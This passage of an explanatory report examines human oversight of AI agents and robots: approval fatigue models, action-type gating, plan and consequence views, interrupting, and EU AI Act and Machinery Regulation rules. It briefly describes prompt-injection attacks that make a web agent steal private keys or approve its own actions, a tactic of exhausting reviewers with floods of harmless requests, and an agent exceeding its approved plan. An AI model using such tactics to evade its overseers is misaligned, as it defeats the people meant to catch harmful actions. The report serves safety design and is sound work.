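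The 13.6 percent figure does not carry over to people confirming a robot's actions. A person standing next to a robot can see a metal bowl more easily than a busy programmer can spot a dangerous line of text, and has more reason to be careful when the fire would be in their own kitchen. A remote approver who answers one short question after another is in a situation more like the testers', but may still do much better or worse than they did.

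The classifier's 89 percent does not carry over to robots either. A language model can often work out what a command will do from its text, but a robot's action is a series of movements, and whether they are dangerous depends on things like where people are standing and what is in a pan. Engineers would need to test a classifier separately for each kind of robot and setting.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in software. When a command is blocked, a coding agent can usually try something else, but a robot may not be able to stop safely halfway through a movement.

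Yang and colleagues' result is probably more useful to robot designers than either catch rate. It suggests that a checker works much better once someone has stated the limits, such as the 30-centimetre rule for the pan of hot oil.

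## Proposals to ask less often and to ask better questions

Even with clear limits, some of a robot's actions will need a person's approval. To get more careful answers, designers have proposed that the robot send fewer requests, ask only about actions that are hard to undo, or show the approver a whole plan or its consequences. They have also proposed that it stop asking and let people interrupt. Researchers have tried most of these ideas on software agents, but only some of the tests measured how many harmful actions people caught.

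### Treating attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer whose attention runs down with each request. A guard, meaning software that screens an agent's actions, gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the guard sends the rest to the reviewer. The chance r that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

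r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th request and stays there.

Suppose a remote approver supervises robots that propose 200 actions in a shift, ten of them harmful, and the guard sends the approver only the highest-scoring actions. The table's figures for harmful actions among the requests are invented. The other values follow from the equation with C = 25, assuming the harmful requests are spread evenly over the shift.

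| Requests per shift | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among them | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 87% | 56% | 38% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

With 200 requests, the approver sees all ten harmful actions but stops fewer than four. With 50 requests, two harmful actions go ahead unseen, but the approver is less tired and stops seven of the other eight.

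The paper applied its model to 125 actions of coding agents. With a capacity of 25, the safest guard sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 percent when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest guard sent 72 percent, and 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 percent when the guard sent everything. When fatigue was left out of the model, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything, because the worst misses carried 50 times the penalty of a needless request.

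These results come from an equation, not a study of people. The paper acknowledges that the benefit of asking less follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. A language model played all three reviewers of the 125 actions, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and they agreed only moderately. Two-thirds of the actions were ones a person should have checked or blocked, a far larger share than in ordinary use, so 64 percent is not a sensible target for a real guard.

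The model also optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every harmful action at first. If the reviewer in the example started by catching 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, and that rate fell in the same proportion as before, even the best setting would stop only about one of the ten harmful actions.

Asking less also works only if the guard is good at picking out harmful actions. If its scores were no better than chance, 50 requests would contain 2.5 harmful actions on average, and the approver would stop about two of them. Sending all 200 would then be the best policy, because even a tired approver stops one in five harmful actions.

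A robot that asks only when it is unsure makes fewer requests, but it doesn't consider how many the reviewer has just answered. The paper suggests choosing requests by how much a review is likely to help, given how much attention the reviewer has left. It also suggests that a guard could learn from its records which actions a reviewer always approves. This would reduce the number of requests, but if a reviewer approved everything without looking, the guard would learn to stop asking.

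An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately, by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the paper's simulation, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26 percent stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250, it did no better than the other guard, and about 80 percent of attacks succeeded. A robot could tire its reviewer without an attacker, for example if a dirty camera lens caused a pointless request every minute.

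### Asking about actions that are hard to undo

A simpler way to choose requests is to sort actions by type. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a web agent from Microsoft Research whose developers label each type of action in advance:

1. If the action is never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page, the agent carries it out.
2. If it is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the agent asks the user.
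3. If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model looks at what has happened so far and decides whether to ask.

The language model's instructions require it to ask before the agent submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before the agent types an ordinary search. If the model is unsure, it should ask.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on 24 attacks, such as web pages with hidden instructions to steal the user's private keys, which work like passwords. None succeeded. But the agent also ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that didn't contain the keys, so when it asked to read a key and the user agreed, it still couldn't find the file. The test therefore shows that the protections worked together, but provides little evidence of how well users judge requests.

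With the protections switched off, hidden instructions could get the agent to steal keys, or to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. Similarly, a robot that can press buttons shouldn't be able to reach the one that approves its actions.

Twelve people also tried the agent on everyday tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it needn't have asked before adding an item to the shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Two thought the number of requests was right, and two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. The researchers didn't plant any harmful requests in these sessions, so they learned which requests annoyed people but not which ones people would have answered correctly.

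*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should explicitly assign a kind of oversight to each type of action, such as payments, deletions and permission changes, though they don't all need the same kind. This is harder for robots, because the same type of action can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A robot that carries a pan across an empty kitchen can easily carry it back, but if the pan is full of hot oil and someone turns into it, the burn is not easy to reverse.

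### A robot's rules for different places

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for approving a robot's actions that depend on the setting. A separate layer of software sits between the robot and the program that plans its actions. Each skill, such as grasping an object, comes with a description of its risk level, the permissions it needs and how to reverse it. The layer checks every request against the rules for the current setting, then allows it, denies it, changes it or sends it to a person. For example, it could make the robot move more slowly or stay further from people, which makes the action safer without using the approver's attention.

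The researchers simulated an arm on a mobile base in a space shared with people. When the robot requested medium- and high-risk skills, the software blocked every request that lacked a person's approval. When the researchers removed the approval step, all of those requests went ahead.

However, a computer generated the approvals at random. The experiment tested whether the gate stays shut without approval, and Qin and colleagues say that it did not test human judgement. The gate would have had the same perfect score with either approver from the earlier example, the one who catches nine in ten harmful requests or the one who catches one in ten.

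The approach also depends on someone describing the setting correctly. In another part of the simulation, the software detected only 24.8 percent of cases where a person came too close after the robot had started moving, mainly because it was designed to ignore people unless the setting was labelled as shared with them. If someone walked into a space with the wrong label, the robot would keep moving.

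A plan for reversing an action doesn't guarantee that the robot can reverse it. In simulation, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3 percent of the time, partly because some skills couldn't be undone. The results depend heavily on probabilities the researchers chose, so they don't predict how a real robot would perform.

### Approving a whole plan

An agent can show the user its plan before it starts, instead of asking about each step. Magentic-UI lists its steps in ordinary language, lets the user edit, reorder or delete them, and begins only after the user accepts the plan. Seven of the twelve people in Mozannar and colleagues' study edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, which suggests that they read them too.

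But checking whether a plan matches one's preferences is different from checking it for danger. One participant, who was new to the system, admitted to being "generally quite lenient on the plans". Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more within a step than the step's description covered. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator were worst at catching this kind of mismatch, which can easily occur when a plan is written in everyday language.

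*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, in a study with 48 people. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the person and the agent, and in how closely the person was involved. When people supervised through plans, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but these people didn't have as large an advantage in stopping such actions once they were visible.

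This suggests that plan approval works mainly by preventing trouble. Chen and colleagues' qualitative results suggest one reason why people fail to step in later. Besides having a control to use, people had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgement. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' own ratings.

A robot's plan can also go out of date. Someone who approves "carry the pan to the table" in the morning may not know that a stool will be in the way at noon. The robot could ask again whenever it has to leave the approved route, and explain why. This would at least alert the person when they can no longer rely on the plan to know what the robot will do.

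### Showing what an action will lead to

A step can look harmless on its own when the problem lies in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

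Their alternative request shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the relevant earlier steps. Above the buttons, the user can read that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, and can open the records that support this. The user still has to judge whether the action breaks the rule. A separate monitor provides the information by recording what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account.

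The researchers compared four kinds of request, with 20 people answering each. The first was the ordinary prompt, which had the 45 percent catch rate. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also included the user's instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth, the consequence view, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result.

| | Ordinary prompt | Exact action | Full log | Consequence view |
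|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per request | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

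Better requests also take longer to answer. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and an approver works for an hour at the median speeds in the table. With the ordinary prompt, they would answer about 220 requests and stop one harmful action on average. With the consequence view, they would answer about 108 and stop 0.8. The consequence view stops more harmful actions if the approver has time to answer every request, or if a guard can pick out the riskiest half for them to answer. If an employer introduced longer requests without reducing their number, people would probably just skim them.

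Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so people had good reason to keep reading them. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and nobody has yet tested the consequence view under those conditions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research showing that an interruption helps only if it makes people think instead of clicking out of habit again.

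The statement of consequences can also be wrong. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A user who trusted the summary might be more likely to approve the seven that the monitor missed. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study to measure how many deliberately wrong summaries people catch.

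When the monitor blocked actions automatically, without asking a person, the number of attacks that caused an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one language model and from 58 to 7 with another, though each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and sending people the cases where evidence is missing, with a note of what is missing. When they hid part of the monitor's records, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 percent, so it helps to have someone who can settle those cases.

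A robot's consequence request could be quite short. The Waymo car in Austin could have asked, "If you answer No, the car will drive past this bus. Are its stop arms folded in?" The robot with the pan could say that it will pass 10 centimetres from the person at the counter, and show the 30-centimetre limit next to that figure. A teacher who thinks 10 centimetres is safe might still approve, but would have to override a written limit.

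A software monitor can trace which file the data came from, but a robot has to predict what will happen in the room. If it predicts that the person at the counter will stand still, its request will describe a pass in which no one gets burned. The approver also needs to know that the robot will do what the request describes. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details change after approval. In a kitchen, those details include where people are standing.

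### Watching and interrupting instead of approving

Some people stop approving individual actions once they know an agent well. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that more experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

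Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when they want to change something. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly argues that delegating a lot and recovering in time may be better oversight than delegating little and inspecting nothing. This is plausible because someone who interrupts has at least noticed something, whereas an approver who says yes to everything provides no protection.

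But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users catch. People may interrupt because Claude is slow or has misunderstood them, and the data don't include how many harmful actions went ahead while nobody was watching. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives its user more to interrupt, so the rate could rise without anyone watching more closely. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users taking a while to change their settings. People who have completed 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, because they liked the tool enough to keep using it.

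One objection is that watching also gets worse with time. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. One participant in Mozannar and colleagues' study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of having one. Another noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway.

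People can also stay busy without checking what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, one participant asked the agent to write the tests, which can work only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

The display can make supervision harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and focusing on one made them less aware of the other. Someone who supervises a robot through a camera feed and a text log would have the same problem.

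Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides watching their agents, they set limits in advance, worked on the plan with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. Reviewing the results is less useful with robots, because by then the robot may already have done physical damage, such as spilling oil.

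Interrupting is a form of veto, so it only works if there is enough time. If a robot carries the pan at half a metre per second, and the person watching needs a second and a half to notice a danger and press the stop button, the robot will travel 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. That is too late when the pan is about to pass 10 centimetres from someone's elbow. At a tenth of a metre per second, the robot would travel 15 centimetres. A low speed limit near people would therefore make watching much more useful, but the danger would still have to become visible while the pan was more than 15 centimetres away from anyone.

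## European law that requires human oversight of AI systems and machines

European law gives the person who oversees a robot the power to stop it, but rarely requires the robot to wait for approval before acting. The two main laws are the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI in general, and the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers the design of machines, including many robots.

### What the AI Act requires

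The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and allows others only under detailed requirements. It calls the second group high-risk systems, and they include AI that keeps certain products safe and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or identifying people. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, contains the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

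- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A system could comply with these requirements without ever asking for a person's consent, as long as its overseer could understand, override and stop it.

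The law requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system (automation bias). Nobody has to show that the overseer resists this tendency. A warning and a short course might satisfy the requirement, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither instructions nor training can prevent the bias.

Article 14 requires human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both people may still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

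The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields could deprive someone of their freedom.

### Who must provide the oversight

The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

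The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk as defined in the AI Act. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace.

However, Article 26 doesn't specify a qualification, a number of training hours or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. It leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A deployer could therefore choose a competent overseer and give them too much to watch, though a regulator might decide that the overseer lacked the "necessary support".

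### What a machine's supervisor can do

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person check on it remotely from time to time.

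The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine operates, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and an alert when a danger requires them to step in. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

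This is remote stopping, which resembles a veto because the machine acts unless someone stops it. However, the machine doesn't have to announce each action or give the supervisor time to object. It can also continue if the supervisory function is on but nobody is paying attention.

The Machinery Regulation relies very little on the human supervisor. An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a remote order. Depending on the risks, it must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Manufacturers must eliminate hazards through design where they can, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

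Other rules in the regulation address problems from the earlier cases. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, and foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why. This rule resembles the proposals for better requests, except that the machine doesn't have to wait for an answer.

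The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. If the manufacturer had set a minimum distance of 30 centimetres, the teacher's ten close passes at the stool couldn't lower it. The rule wouldn't help if the manufacturer had also thought 10 centimetres was safe.

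The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, so a kitchen robot for the home may not have to follow these rules. It also excludes ordinary motor vehicles, and a car like Waymo's would count as one.

### Which rules apply to robots, and when

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervisors apply. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

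| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on supervisors |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for sensitive uses, such as biometrics and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in some other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The Digital Omnibus also changed how the AI Act treats machines, so Article 14 will no longer apply directly to the AI that keeps a robot safe. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's other design rules. These include the potential for human oversight, according to an explanatory memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website.

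However, the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26. The requirements it must carry over include quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but not the deployer's duty to choose a competent overseer. The Machinery Regulation allows national rules that protect workers, and these could fill the gap.

The Digital Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Another exemption usually lets a company keep selling a high-risk model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk rules if it sold at least one unit before those rules start to apply and the design doesn't change significantly.

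### One warehouse robot

Suppose a company uses driverless trucks to carry pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A machine-learning system detects people and makes the trucks brake, and a supervisor in an office watches eight trucks on a screen. The table shows when a person would have to approve a truck's actions under the laws as currently written, once they apply. The last row assumes the trucks also use their cameras to identify intruders by their faces, which other laws may forbid.

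| Action | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Starting work in the morning | Not if the truck can start automatically without creating a hazard |
| Choosing a route and collecting a pallet | No |
| Passing a worker | No, but the truck must be able to do so safely by itself |
| Leaving its permitted area | Approval isn't enough, because the control system must prevent this |
| Moving again after an emergency stop | A person must first release the stop |
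| Blocking a door because of a face match | Yes, two people must confirm the match |

Apart from the face match, the supervisor doesn't have to approve any of the truck's ordinary work. The company could choose to require approval for risky actions, such as lifting a pallet above a walkway, but neither law has a general rule requiring this.

Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. The Patriot crews had no such protection in 2003, when an order to make the launchers ready also led to a launch. But the regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart without human action if this creates no hazard, so a worker who releases the stop shouldn't assume that the machine will wait for another command.

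The regulation mentions "confirmation" for controls that can perform several actions. If the same button can raise or lower a forklift's forks, the display must show which action the operator has selected and, where necessary, the operator must confirm it. This helps catch an operator's slip, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm actions the forklift selects itself.

Article 14 lets an overseer disregard an AI system's output, so the Commission will have to be careful when it adapts the article for machines. If supervisors could disregard the person detector's output, they could tell a truck to drive on when it had correctly stopped for someone. The Machinery Regulation now prevents this by requiring a truck to keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. In Austin, a person's wrong answer let a car drive on after it had stopped for good reason. It would be safer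 to let supervisors keep a truck from moving, but not let them override its stop for a person.

The company may also use AI to manage its workers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields whose high-risk rules start in December 2027. Articles 14 and 26 could apply directly to software that assessed the warehouse staff's performance, though they wouldn't apply directly to the AI that makes the trucks brake.

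### Green's case against oversight rules

A legal duty to oversee a system may do harm if people can't perform it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills, on how public bodies should use algorithms. Green found that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect.

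Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A public body that might have rejected an unreliable algorithm can adopt it because a human reviewer will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the reviewer misses one, the public body and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer. After the second Patriot shootdown, an Army board similarly recommended reprimanding the officer who hadn't aborted the missiles in time.

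Green doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms altogether. The proposal is to require evidence before a public body adopts an algorithm:

1. The public body explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provides evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without enough evidence, it doesn't use the algorithm.
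2. It publishes this explanation and waits for democratic review and approval.

Public approval of every warehouse truck would be excessive, but it makes sense to demand evidence there too. Before relying on its supervisor, the company could mix simulated hazards with ordinary alerts while the supervisor watched all eight trucks. If the supervisor caught 29 hazards in a row, the company could be 95 percent confident that the catch rate was above 90 percent, assuming that the simulated hazards were as hard to spot as real ones. If only one alert in 100 were a hazard, to keep the test realistic, the test would take about 2,900 alerts.

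Green writes about decisions such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial, where the person overseeing the algorithm may never learn that it was wrong. A truck driving into a shelf is a much more obvious failure, so the evidence against oversight of government algorithms doesn't show that supervisors of robots would do equally badly.

### Why a stop can help even when detection is poor

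A defender of oversight rules could reply that being able to stop a machine is useful even if the overseer fails to foresee most dangers. Suppose a software fault would make the trucks hit ten shelves before the end of the shift. A supervisor who fails to foresee the first collision can still stop the trucks afterwards and prevent the other nine. The supervisor doesn't need to be watching if a worker phones them.

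The rules also make responsibility clearer, because Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. After an accident, an authority could ask whether the deployer had trained the overseer and given them the power to stop the system. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which could help investigators find out what happened. These duties partly address Green's concern about blame, although they don't prevent an employer from dismissing the overseer.

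This argument supports having a stop button and a person in charge of it, but it hardly supports allowing a machine that would be too dangerous without them. A truck could crush someone in its first collision, before anyone stops it.

Green's objection therefore applies less to the Machinery Regulation, which requires an autonomous machine to perform its own safety functions, than to Article 14 of the AI Act, which makes effective human oversight a requirement. But Article 14 is meant to work alongside the Act's other requirements, and is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met them.

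### Whether anyone has to test the overseer

Neither law sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum reaction time for overseers. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is challenging to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and tests of compliance will probably be complex.

Standards could eventually fill this gap, but harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14, but national guidance can't set a binding catch rate for the whole EU.

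The law sets stricter requirements for the machine than for the person overseeing it. The Machinery Regulation requires a special conformity assessment for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, and users must be able to test a machine's safety functions where applicable. The warehouse company could therefore test whether its trucks brake for a person, but neither law explicitly requires it to test whether the supervisor would notice a truck failing to brake.
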